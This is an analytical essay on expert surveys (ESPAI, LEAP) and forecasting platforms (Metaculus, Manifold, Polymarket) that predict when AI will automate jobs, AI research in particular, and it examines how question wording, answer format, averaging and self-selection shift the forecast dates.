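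- A third group would forecast when machines could do every job in a world where employers had promised to keep all their staff. An earlier date than usual would suggest that people had been thinking about adoption.

Finally, some respondents should see both questions side by side and be able to revise their answers. It would be especially useful to know which date they changed.

### A paper and a researcher

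For AI research, two other ESPAI questions allow a cleaner comparison than HLMI and FAOL. Respondents expected AI to produce a publishable paper by 2042, but put the automation of the AI researcher's job in 2053 at the earliest. Neither question included the instruction about science or followed the request to name the hardest job, so the gap of at least 11 years must have other causes.

Here it makes sense for the job to get a somewhat later date than the task, because writing a paper is only one part of the job. Suppose there are five other parts, such as telling a real result from a bug or training junior colleagues. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of being automatable by 2042, the whole job would have a chance of under 2%. For the whole job to have a 50% chance, each part would need a chance of about 89%.

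The delay between automating some of a researcher's tasks and automating the whole job depends on how closely the parts of the job are linked. An AI that can design a study, run it and write it up convincingly must already be fairly good at telling a real result from a bug, so the delay for that part should be short. Training junior colleagues may require different abilities, although a laboratory might not need junior colleagues if AI does all its research.

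The standards differ as well. The question about papers requires one that a leading conference "could" accept, while the question about jobs requires machines to be better than human researchers. ESPAI's question about mathematical theorems requires a system to prove publishable ones "routinely", but the question about papers has no such word. A system that wrote one acceptable paper in fifty attempts might therefore meet the standard for papers, even though no laboratory would want to replace its staff with it.

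The HLMI forecast implies a third date for AI research, 2047, at least six years earlier than the one respondents gave when the question named the job. The same survey can therefore support three answers to when researchers expect AI to take over AI research, which are 2042 based on the question about a paper, 2047 based on the one about every task, and some time after 2053 based on the one about the job.

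Surveys could narrow this down by asking about the steps between single tasks and the whole job. For example, they could ask when AI will be able to choose a research question that experts find worthwhile, run a programme of related studies for a year without help, or lead a team. If the dates rose gradually from 2042, they would show which parts of the job respondents expect to take longest to automate. If they all fell in the 2040s while the date for "AI researcher" stayed decades later, the word "job" would be the likely cause of the gap.

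### Which date people quote

Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI, FAOL or both. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Seven articles are too few to measure how common this is, and they don't show that the writers picked the date that suited them. A writer who wanted a single representative figure had legitimate reasons to choose 2047, the HLMI date. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, and the definition of HLMI is closer to what most writers mean by "artificial general intelligence". Grace and colleagues also note that the dates for HLMI resemble those from other judgement-based forecasts, whereas the dates for FAOL are later than all of them.

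The result is still misleading. Three of the six articles are about catastrophic or existential risk from AI, where an early date makes the subject look more urgent. Their readers learn that researchers see a 50% chance that machines will surpass humans at everything by 2047, but not that other researchers from the same pool, in the same month, gave a date almost seventy years later for what should be the same achievement.

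### Should the two questions be merged?

Adamczewski proposes to solve this problem by publishing a single forecast. He pools the answers to both questions, with equal weight on each question, and takes the median respondent's probability for each year. The merged forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

He argues for merging the two results mainly on practical grounds. Most people will remember only one number whatever the survey team publishes, and publishing two lets readers choose the one that fits what they already believe. He also argues that the two questions are the same question in different words, so averaging their answers is no stranger than averaging the two answer formats, which the ESPAI team has always done. To the objection that researchers may have no stable opinion to average, he replies that scientists routinely combine things that are partly alike and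 partly different. He is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

Consistency is a good argument for merging the task and occupation dates, but a weaker one than it looks. The two answer formats ask about the same event in the same words, whereas nobody has shown that respondents understand "every task" and "every occupation" as the same event. If they don't, the merged date describes neither. If one of the questions is misleading, averaging keeps half of the error, and it would be better to find out which question is at fault and rewrite it.

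The merged date also depends on the choice to weight the questions equally. If each answer counted the same instead, HLMI would make up 69% of the total and the merged date would be earlier. Combining the forecasts into a single number also doesn't prevent selective quotation. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* presents the merged forecast under a title that encourages readers to expect later dates.

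Merging the two results also hides that they contradict each other, which is the most informative thing about them. Adamczewski suggests telling readers that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048, but the people asked about tasks gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Reporting both dates, with the wording that produced each, takes only one more sentence and gives readers a more accurate idea of how unsettled expert opinion is.

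## How much do answer format, averaging and sampling matter?

ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI, 2047, combines answers to two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents gave a number of years, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. In the fixed-years format, where they gave percentages, it reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random and used the same definition of HLMI in both, so a difference of opinion between the groups can't explain the gap.

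### Asking for a year or for a percentage

The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and for other milestones. When asked how likely it was that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent answered 50%. Adamczewski found that only about 15% of those asked to name the date by which the chance would reach 50% gave 2043 or later.

Nobody has established why this happens. Respondents may take the periods listed in the question as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that the plausible range extends to 50 years, and so give a low probability for the first period and a middling one for the second. Someone filling in an empty box has no such hint and may write a round number like 10 or 20.

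The effect doesn't appear in every survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI would be able to perceive and feel, and found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.882). Respondents couldn't answer "never" in the fixed-probabilities format, which should have made its dates earlier, if anything. The survey covered a different subject and offered different years, so it doesn't cast doubt on ESPAI's result, but it suggests that the size of the gap depends on the details of the question.

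An interviewer asked Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, whether anyone should pay attention to results that vary this much. Grace replied that very noisy answers could still be good evidence once averaged. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes and rejects this reply. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that a format introduces into everyone's answers. Averaging across the two formats would cancel such errors only if they were equal and opposite, and there is no evidence that they are.

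### From three points to one curve

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the HLMI date as coming from a "complicated aggregate forecast". The 2023 version took three steps, starting with cleaning the data. The team removed answers in which the probability fell over time, since anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. If someone's probabilities added up to exactly 100 and they had also given falling probabilities elsewhere, the team assumed they had misunderstood and removed those answers too. In total, the team removed about 1,350 of 17,793 answers, including incomplete and non-numerical ones.

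The team then fitted a gamma curve, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, to each person's three points. Two numbers define the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, so it can't always match three points. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20 years. Only one gamma curve passes through both points, and it reaches 90% after 52 to 53 years. That curve fits well if the respondent's answer for 90% is 50 years, but no gamma curve can match all three answers if it is 200 years.

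In such cases, the team's software chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Adamczewski found that the worst of these curves matched two of a respondent's answers but missed the third, which was always the one for 10% or 90%. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's 2024 summary of the results, one reader asked why the team hadn't used a curve with three parameters. Adamczewski tried one such curve, the generalised gamma, but it couldn't match every set of answers. He then used curves designed to pass through all three points, and also tried other standard curves and a different measure of error. The combined forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

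In the last step, the team takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. Averaging the years instead wouldn't give a useful forecast, because the team enters "never" as 100 million years. For example, the average of respondents' waits for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years.

### Mean or median

If three respondents give an event a 2%, 5% and 80% chance of happening by a certain year, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. The mean isn't close to anyone's answer, and a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that two of the three consider the event very unlikely. The median would still be 5% if the third person had said 6% or 100%, so it doesn't show how much the respondents disagree.

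For a later year, the same three people might say 10%, 95% and 99%. The mean would then be 68% and the median 95%. ESPAI's answers follow this pattern, so the choice between mean and median affects the dates much more than the choice of curve does.

The effect is greatest for distant dates. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the mean forecast for FAOL reached 50% in 2110, close to the published 2116, but didn't reach 80% until 2843. Yet the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format gave FAOL a 90% chance within 100 years. The 2843 date reflects a minority who gave FAOL little chance even in the very long run. As long as more than a fifth of the curves stay near zero, the mean can't reach 80%, even if everyone else is certain.

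Whether the mean or the median is better depends on the purpose. The mean is reasonable for someone who wants a probability and has no grounds for trusting one respondent over another, because it gives every view equal weight. The median is better for describing what a typical researcher thinks. Adamczewski uses the median but has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement.

He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%. If the lower answer is 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%.

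### How far apart the respondents are

Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show the wide spread that any average leaves out. For each question below, 70% of respondents gave answers between the low and high figures.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Low (15th percentile) | Median | High (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
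| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Each row comes from a single answer format, so format can't explain the spread within a row. That spread reflects real disagreement, or at least different guesses.

A casual reader could mistake the narrow 95% confidence band around each forecast in Grace and colleagues' charts for agreement among respondents. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion, and it is narrow because so many people answered (1,714 for HLMI). A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

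Respondents are most polarised about occupations. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority give FAOL a very low probability and a minority give it a high one. For 2080 both groups are large, and even for 2500 a significant minority is far from convinced. The mean reaches 50% in 2116, around when the two groups are equal in size. That year is a poor guide to what individual respondents believe, because the mean can be 50% even if few of them give FAOL an even chance of happening by then.

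### Who answered, and who didn't

In 2023, 85% of contactable researchers didn't take part, and no choice of curve or average can correct for that. AI Impacts tried to reach people with no special interest in the subject by paying them. It first offered payment to a random group of 1,003 authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50. More money might not have helped, since a member of the team recalled in the comments on Grace's summary that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

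Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

These imbalances matter only if the people who didn't reply have different views. Citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of HLMI, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the average rate. Correcting for this would make the forecast date less than a year earlier.

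Suppose industry researchers made up 30% of non-respondents, and so about 18% of respondents. Even if they expected HLMI 20 years earlier than academics did, weighting them correctly would move the average by only about two years. Staff at the leading AI companies may expect HLMI even sooner, but they are only part of industry.

Critics worry more that people's opinions affected whether they replied, and a public profile doesn't usually reveal those opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspects such surveys attract junior people and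 those keen to be heard. A commenter on Grace's summary pointed out that leading medical journals generally want response rates above 60%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) replies by citing an analysis of 199 surveys that implies a response rate of around 10% for a mailing list this long. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as respondents overall.

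This is strong evidence that a group of worried activists didn't produce the extinction result. It is weaker evidence that the dates are unbiased, because the comparison with people who had thought little about the subject concerns extinction, and a vague invitation doesn't deter people who are enthusiastic about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Some of that bias would remain even if everyone replied, because people who think AI has no future are unlikely to work in it. AI Impacts accepts that it could do more to measure the problem, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

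A rough calculation shows how strong self-selection would have to be to shift the result much. Suppose half of the respondents give HLMI an 80% chance by some year and the other half give it 20%, for a mean of 50%. If the first half were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the mean among all researchers would be 44%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 35%. One defender of the survey in the comments considered a threefold difference implausible, noting that the largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold.

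The answer format has as large an effect as the threefold case. Respondents who were given fixed years gave HLMI an average chance of 35% by 2043, but the forecast from those given fixed probabilities had passed 50% by then. Self-selection may well have shifted the dates by some years, but the format's effect is larger and better established.

### Which results hold up

The order of the milestones is much more reliable than their dates. HLMI comes before FAOL in both answer formats, and with either the mean or the median. In 2016, respondents in both formats expected AI to take longer to master AI research than to master surgery.

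The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 also remains after accounting for answer format. Among people given the fixed-probabilities format, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years, with a confidence interval of 8 to 17. Even the 34-year wait from the fixed-years format in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast for 2022. Self-selection could explain the shift only if different kinds of people chose to reply in each year.

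In both formats, the median respondent gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years.

The exact years are unreliable. Changing the answer format alone moves the 50% date for HLMI by 17 years, and the 80% date for FAOL depends almost entirely on how analysts treat people who think it may never happen. The date for automating AI researchers is even less reliable, since the answers in the two formats contradicted each other in 2016. ESPAI supports the claim that researchers expect their own job to be automated after a surgeon's, but not a claim about the decade in which AI could take over their job.

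## What do Metaculus and other platforms predict?

One of the most-cited forecasts on Metaculus is for the arrival of the first "general AI system". On 20 June 2026, the median was February 2033, fourteen years before ESPAI's date for HLMI. This forecast isn't about automated AI research specifically, and no Metaculus question with many forecasters covers the whole job of an AI researcher. Metaculus and other platforms do have questions about related events, with between two and nearly two thousand forecasters each.

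### From many forecasts to one number

Metaculus users answer questions about dates by drawing a probability curve instead of entering a single percentage, and the site combines everyone's curves. A forecast remains active until the user changes or withdraws it.

Metaculus illustrates the calculation with three users. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. When Cedar joins with 20%, the prediction drops to 60%, the middle of the three answers. If Cedar had said 1%, it would still be 60%. This limits the influence of cranks, but also of someone with unusually good information.

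*Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who complains that "you can't size your bets" on Metaculus, so a bluffer counts as much as an expert. In a prediction market, traders who are sure that a price is wrong can bet heavily against it, with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi or play money on Manifold. In theory this should make prices more accurate, but on questions that both Metaculus and Manifold carried, Metaculus' median has been more accurate on average than Manifold's price.

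After an event happens, Metaculus scores each forecaster's probability curve by its height at the actual date, so forecasters do well if they put a lot of probability near that date. The site averages this score over the time the question was due to stay open. A "baseline" score compares the forecast with one that spreads probability evenly over all possible dates, and a "peer" score compares it with other people's forecasts.

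Manifold has a copy of the Metaculus general AI question with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In April 2026, its 23 traders had an expected date of 2036, three years after the Metaculus median. The traders may not be more sceptical, because Manifold shows the average date, which is later than the median when the later dates are more spread out than the earlier ones. The Metaculus forecast is spread out in this way, with its middle half running from March 2029, about four years before the median, to June 2041, more than eight years after it.

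Some real-money markets let traders bet on company announcements. In early 2025, traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence that year at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. OpenAI made no such announcement. An announcement is easy to verify, but a company can make one for publicity or avoid one for legal reasons, so these prices were poor evidence of what AI could do.

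### A coding test and a model car

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (question number 5121), set four tests that a single system has to pass:

- It holds a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions and can't reliably tell it from a human.
- It answers at least 90% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
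- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.
- It controls a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

The programming test is the only one close to the work of a software engineer or an AI researcher, and it is narrow. Each APPS exercise describes a small program. The AI gets one attempt, and its solution must pass every test case. The exercises are roughly like the coding questions in a job interview. They don't require working out what a customer needs, changing a large program that other people wrote, or keeping it running afterwards.

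None of the four tests involves choosing a research question, designing an experiment or deciding whether a result is real, so one system could pass them all before AI could do an AI researcher's job. But AI could also automate AI research first, since the job doesn't require building model cars or passing for human. The median for question 5121 is therefore neither the earliest nor the latest plausible date for automated AI research.

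AI is already doing research without having met these criteria. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents, by the company's own count, were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. That output doesn't bring AI closer to meeting the criterion that a robot assemble a model car.

Somebody also has to run the tests, and AI companies tend to move on to harder benchmarks once their models do well on the old ones. By early 2025, many of the best models had no published result on MMLU or APPS. Errors in the benchmarks could cause delays too. If more than a tenth of the APPS exercises had faulty test cases, even a perfect programmer couldn't reach 90%.

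People still use the Metaculus date as a general forecast. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts it alongside the forecasts of well-known individuals, treating them all as predictions of when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasts, and it certainly is for the Metaculus one, which also requires robotics.

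Others think the criteria are too easy. In April 2026, the price on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the system that meets them artificial general intelligence. Only seven people had traded, and the outcome depends on the creator's opinion, so the figure is weak evidence. Both complaints can be right, because the criteria can be too easy as a test of research ability and too hard as a test of everything else.

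### The closest questions to automated AI research

Metaculus' closest question is *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), which covers two risk levels OpenAI defined for AI that speeds up AI research. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* reproduces the definitions. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

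"Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or the ability to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. The second sign could appear while people still chose the research directions, so AI might not be able to do the whole job even at "Critical".

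In autumn 2025, the median forecasts from 45 forecasters were that OpenAI would report "High" capability on 16 December 2028 and "Critical" capability in September 2031. OpenAI could report a capability some time after reaching it, or not at all. It introduced the category in April 2025 to replace "Model Autonomy", and could redefine it again. The forecasts are also a year old. The research output that Fortune described sounds at least equal to the help of a good assistant, and forecasters who knew about it might have chosen earlier dates.

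The OpenAI question on Metaculus has only 45 forecasters. The dashboard for Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of questions about AI and jobs, labels a question well-populated if it has at least 60. A slightly earlier copy of the OpenAI question, with 42 forecasters, had a median of October 2032 for "Critical". The median had moved 13 months earlier, to September 2031, by the time there were 45 forecasters, although existing forecasters may also have changed their predictions.

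Accuracy improved with the number of forecasters up to about ten and only slowly after that, at least on 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year. By that measure, 45 forecasters are enough, but the two who had answered Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) by July 2025 are too few. Even a large crowd's forecast can be unstable. In February 2025, when Metaculus' question on general AI had 1,499 forecasters, the median was April 2030. By October, the median had moved three and a half years later.

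Manifold's market *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* does cover the whole job. To meet its criteria, AI must be able to do everything a current AI researcher does, including thinking of new ideas, brainstorming with colleagues, debugging, reviewing code and writing papers. This is more specific than ESPAI's questionnaire, which left respondents to imagine the job for themselves. But the AI can qualify by mastering a single field, such as interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), so AI researchers in other fields might still have jobs that machines can't do.

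Market prices can be unreliable when few people trade. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires an AI to find and make three successive improvements to itself, each worth at least 5% on a standard benchmark, without human help in between. In March 2026, when two people had traded, its headline date was April 2030. However, the price was 50% for both "before December 2029" and "before December 2030", which implies no chance of success in the year between. In a busy market, someone would have profited by correcting the prices.

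### Questions about coding

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has AI agents starting to automate AI research in 2027. Metaculus runs a series of questions based on the scenario, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. Metaculus question series have leaderboards but no prize money or medals.

Manifold also has markets on the scenario. One, *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, is on whether AI will surpass all living humans at coding by January 2027. In April 2025, its creator clarified that the AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing a system's architecture and monitoring it. Technical work specific to AI research is exempt, so the market could resolve "yes" even if AI could not do an AI researcher's job.

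Manifold traders in March 2026 gave a 48% chance that AI would be able to do everything taught in a computer science degree, in another market on which of the scenario's predictions for 2026 would come true. A degree is a clearer standard than a job because it has a syllabus and exams. But it is a lower bar than replacing any developer, since new graduates usually can't do everything a senior developer does.

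Some Metaculus questions sound much broader than their resolution criteria. *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) has "competent programmers" in its web address, but it only requires AI to solve self-contained coding problems on the first try. In March 2025, the median forecast was 2027. *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) resolved on 7 July 2021, although programmers still wrote most programs that year.

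A stricter definition can be difficult to apply. In the comments on a market about "entry-level" AI coders, Manifold traders couldn't agree on what the AI would have to do. One argued that existing systems could already do the work, just not very well, and another replied that they couldn't replace entry-level coders. A third said that going back and forth with managers is harder than it looks. A fourth said that some junior jobs had already disappeared because a senior developer could give the work to an AI agent. If so, AI can remove the need for a junior developer without being able to do the whole job.

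A series of Manifold markets covers the delay between AI passing a test and doing the job. One market listed on the page of Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* gives a 92% chance that industry will be using AI programmers at entry level within five years of AI surpassing humans on a competitive programming benchmark. Another gives a 37% chance that the first model to master Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, will be employable as a software engineer. The second market doesn't allow an extra five years, which probably explains much of the difference. The prices suggest that these traders expect AI to become useful in the job some time after it passes the tests.

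### Questions about jobs

Metaculus's most recent forecasts for software engineering are about a different event, the number of software developers working in the United States. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast was 6.7% fewer developers in 2030 than in 2025, and 10.4% fewer in 2035. Of the 15 occupations in the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, software development had the largest expected fall by 2035. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that the number would grow by more than 4.9%.

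The median forecast was that developers' hourly wages would rise 9.7% by 2035, compared with 3% for all US employees. This would fit with the employment forecast if AI did the simpler work and the remaining developers produced more. However, 38 people answered the wage question and 61 answered the employment question, so the two medians come from partly different groups. Forecasters also disagreed unusually strongly about employment in 2035. The typical distance between one person's forecast curve and the combined curve was more than twice the median for the site.

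On Metaculus' *Software Developers*, professional forecaster Adonis da Silva considers it plausible that AI will be excellent at software development within two years without eliminating the role. Users of Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* give reasons why employment could rise or fall. Cheaper software could make more projects worthwhile, but developers' high wages give employers a reason to cut jobs, and companies may adopt AI faster for software than for other work. None of these forecasts includes a date by which AI could do the job.

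Metaculus reported that forecasters in the hub's first round expected total US employment to fall by around 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%. The forecasters expected employment in the occupations most exposed to AI to fall by 17.2%.

Even an exact employment figure can mislead about automation. Manifold's *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%* uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of "computer programmers", a separate category from software developers. The Bureau expects programmer openings to come only from people leaving existing jobs, partly because developers now do some of the same tasks. The count could fall sharply because employers changed people's job titles.

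Metaculus also has a forecast of developers' opinions, *What percentage of developers in 2026 will believe that AI will eventually*, in which 143 people together estimated that 17.8% of developers would say AI will one day fully replace them. Three times as many people answered this question as had forecast when OpenAI would report automated AI research.

| Question | What has to happen | People | Median (middle half, where given) | Date of reading |
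|---|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system, Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including APPS and the model car | About 1,900 | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 20 June 2026 |
| "High" self-improvement, Metaculus | OpenAI reports that AI helps each researcher as much as a skilled assistant | 45 | 16 December 2028 | Autumn 2025 |
| "Critical" self-improvement, Metaculus | OpenAI reports that AI can fully automate AI research | 45 | September 2031 | Autumn 2025 |
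| Competition-level coding, Metaculus | AI solves over 80% of problems on the first try | 139 | 2027 (2025 to 2029) | March 2025 |
| US software developers in 2035, Metaculus | Employment changes relative to 2025 | 61 | −10.4% (−31.8% to +4.9%) | 5 December 2026 |
| Computer science degree, Manifold | AI can do everything the degree teaches by the end of 2026 | 61 | 48% chance | March 2026 |

### What forecasters gain from distant questions

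Metaculus' scoring rule gives people very little reason to work hard on a question like number 5121, which opened in August 2020 and is due to close in December 2199. If the question resolves early, Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole period and counts the time after the event as zero. If the system arrived in February 2033, about 7% of the period would have passed, so someone who had averaged a baseline score of 50 since the first day would end up with about 3.5.

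This rule encourages users to forecast honestly. For example, a question about whether anyone new will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. Without the zeros, users could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later, because an early landing would reward their high forecasts. Even with the rule, a small, distant reward isn't worth much effort.

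Metaculus replies that its users have motives other than money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares them to Wikipedia editors, who enjoy contributing to something useful, and adds that forecasters also want to be right and to learn about the world. The general AI question had 654 comments by June 2026, so people clearly think about it without being paid. It is harder to know how many of the 1,900 forecasters studied the criteria closely and how many simply entered the year they expect human-level AI.

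Market prices may also understate the probability of events that traders fear. Winnings are worthless after a catastrophe, so traders who think an event would cause one have reason to bet against it, however likely they think it is. This would push the price below their real estimate. One trader on the *AI 2027* coding market explained a bet by writing "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." Metaculus users don't stake money, but a high score would also be of little use to them after a catastrophe.

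### A self-selected crowd and its record

Metaculus' forecasters like forecasting and chose to answer questions about AI. The site lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects, and many people in the effective altruism movement take the possibility of powerful AI very seriously. Metaculus acknowledges that combining forecasts works only if "the whole group is not biased in the same way". Forecasters who joined because they expected dramatic progress could well share a bias towards early dates.

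The best argument for trusting crowd forecasts is their record of accuracy. In the tournament run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the community prediction beat 99.5% of participants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. These results cover many subjects besides AI. For AI alone, Metaculus analysed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions answered with a number or date.

The analysis scored yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.207, the same as giving the correct answer a probability of 54.5% every time. A critic understandably called this performance "near chance".

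Metaculus responds that the score depends on how predictable the questions are. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 40% scores 0.24 on average, and nobody can do better without more information. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This answers the charge of guessing well, but it also shows that 64 questions are too few to establish that the crowd is well calibrated.

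The community did better on numbers and dates, with an average error score of 0.096 compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the possible range. Beating an even spread is a low standard, since almost anyone who follows AI could rule out part of the range. Metaculus also used its own data and had an interest in a good result, as a commenter pointed out when asking to reproduce the analysis. The questions covered company funding, laws and the popularity of research fields as well as AI's abilities, and Metaculus concedes that doing well on them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

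Crowd forecasts have sometimes underestimated the speed of AI progress, although critics consider the crowd too enthusiastic about AI. On "When will programs write programs for us?", the median forecast among 170 forecasters was November 2026, more than five years after the question resolved. They had given less than a 25% chance that it would happen as early as it did.

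## What do panels of experts and superforecasters predict?

LEAP, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same questions to a panel chosen by its organisers, whereas Metaculus is open to anyone and users answer only the questions that interest them. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform top professionals in every kind of desk job before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it happened. LEAP's headline results don't include a separate date for programmers or AI researchers. The closest results are this forecast, an earlier one about 2030 that the organisers initially misreported, and a small pilot study on what would follow if AI matched top researchers.

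### Who is on the panel

LEAP is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Of the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The organisers wanted people a government would be likely to consult, so they looked for highly cited academics, contributors to leading AI models and staff of think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. ESPAI's organisers, by contrast, wrote to every author they could reach at their chosen venues.

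Murphy and colleagues report that only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry recruitment list (about 3%) and 96 of the 881 on the policy list (11%) took part. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among invitees, although the organisers counted anyone working on AI safety as having such ties. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of participants.

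To correct for this, the organisers give more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, so that the panel resembles the invited group in age, employer and several other respects. Weighting reduced the share of the panel with ties to effective altruism to 12% and barely changed the forecasts. As with ESPAI, it can't correct for differences in opinion that nobody recorded.

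LEAP's respondents put in more effort than most people who fill in surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each set of five or six questions and the median superforecaster spent 90, while ESPAI's whole questionnaire took about 16 minutes. Panelists also explain their answers in writing, and the organisers award prizes for the best explanations. The workload may have discouraged some experts, since the number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% between the second and third.

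Murphy and colleagues found little sign that economists were more sceptical than industry staff. They compared the four fields in pairs on every forecast related to the speed of AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons (8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%. With around 70 people in most groups, the tests could have missed moderate differences. Superforecasters' answers were indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, and where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress.

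Individual experts disagree, whatever their field. Across the questions that asked for a range, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from the width of each expert's own range. Even if the whole panel agreed, the typical member would still be very unsure.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The first wave, in summer 2025, described three scenarios for AI ability at the end of 2030. The table gives the parts of each scenario about software and research, with the average share of the panel that experts expected to choose it as the best match. The "moderate" figure is 100% minus the other two.

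| Scenario | Software engineering | Research | Expected share of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | AI reviews literature and cleans data, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | 28% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid improvements, but no revolutionary inventions | 49% |
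| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months | 23% |

As in ESPAI, the question is whether AI can do the work, not whether people adopt it. The AI has to be about as reliable as a professional, at a computing cost no higher than the professional's pay for the same time.

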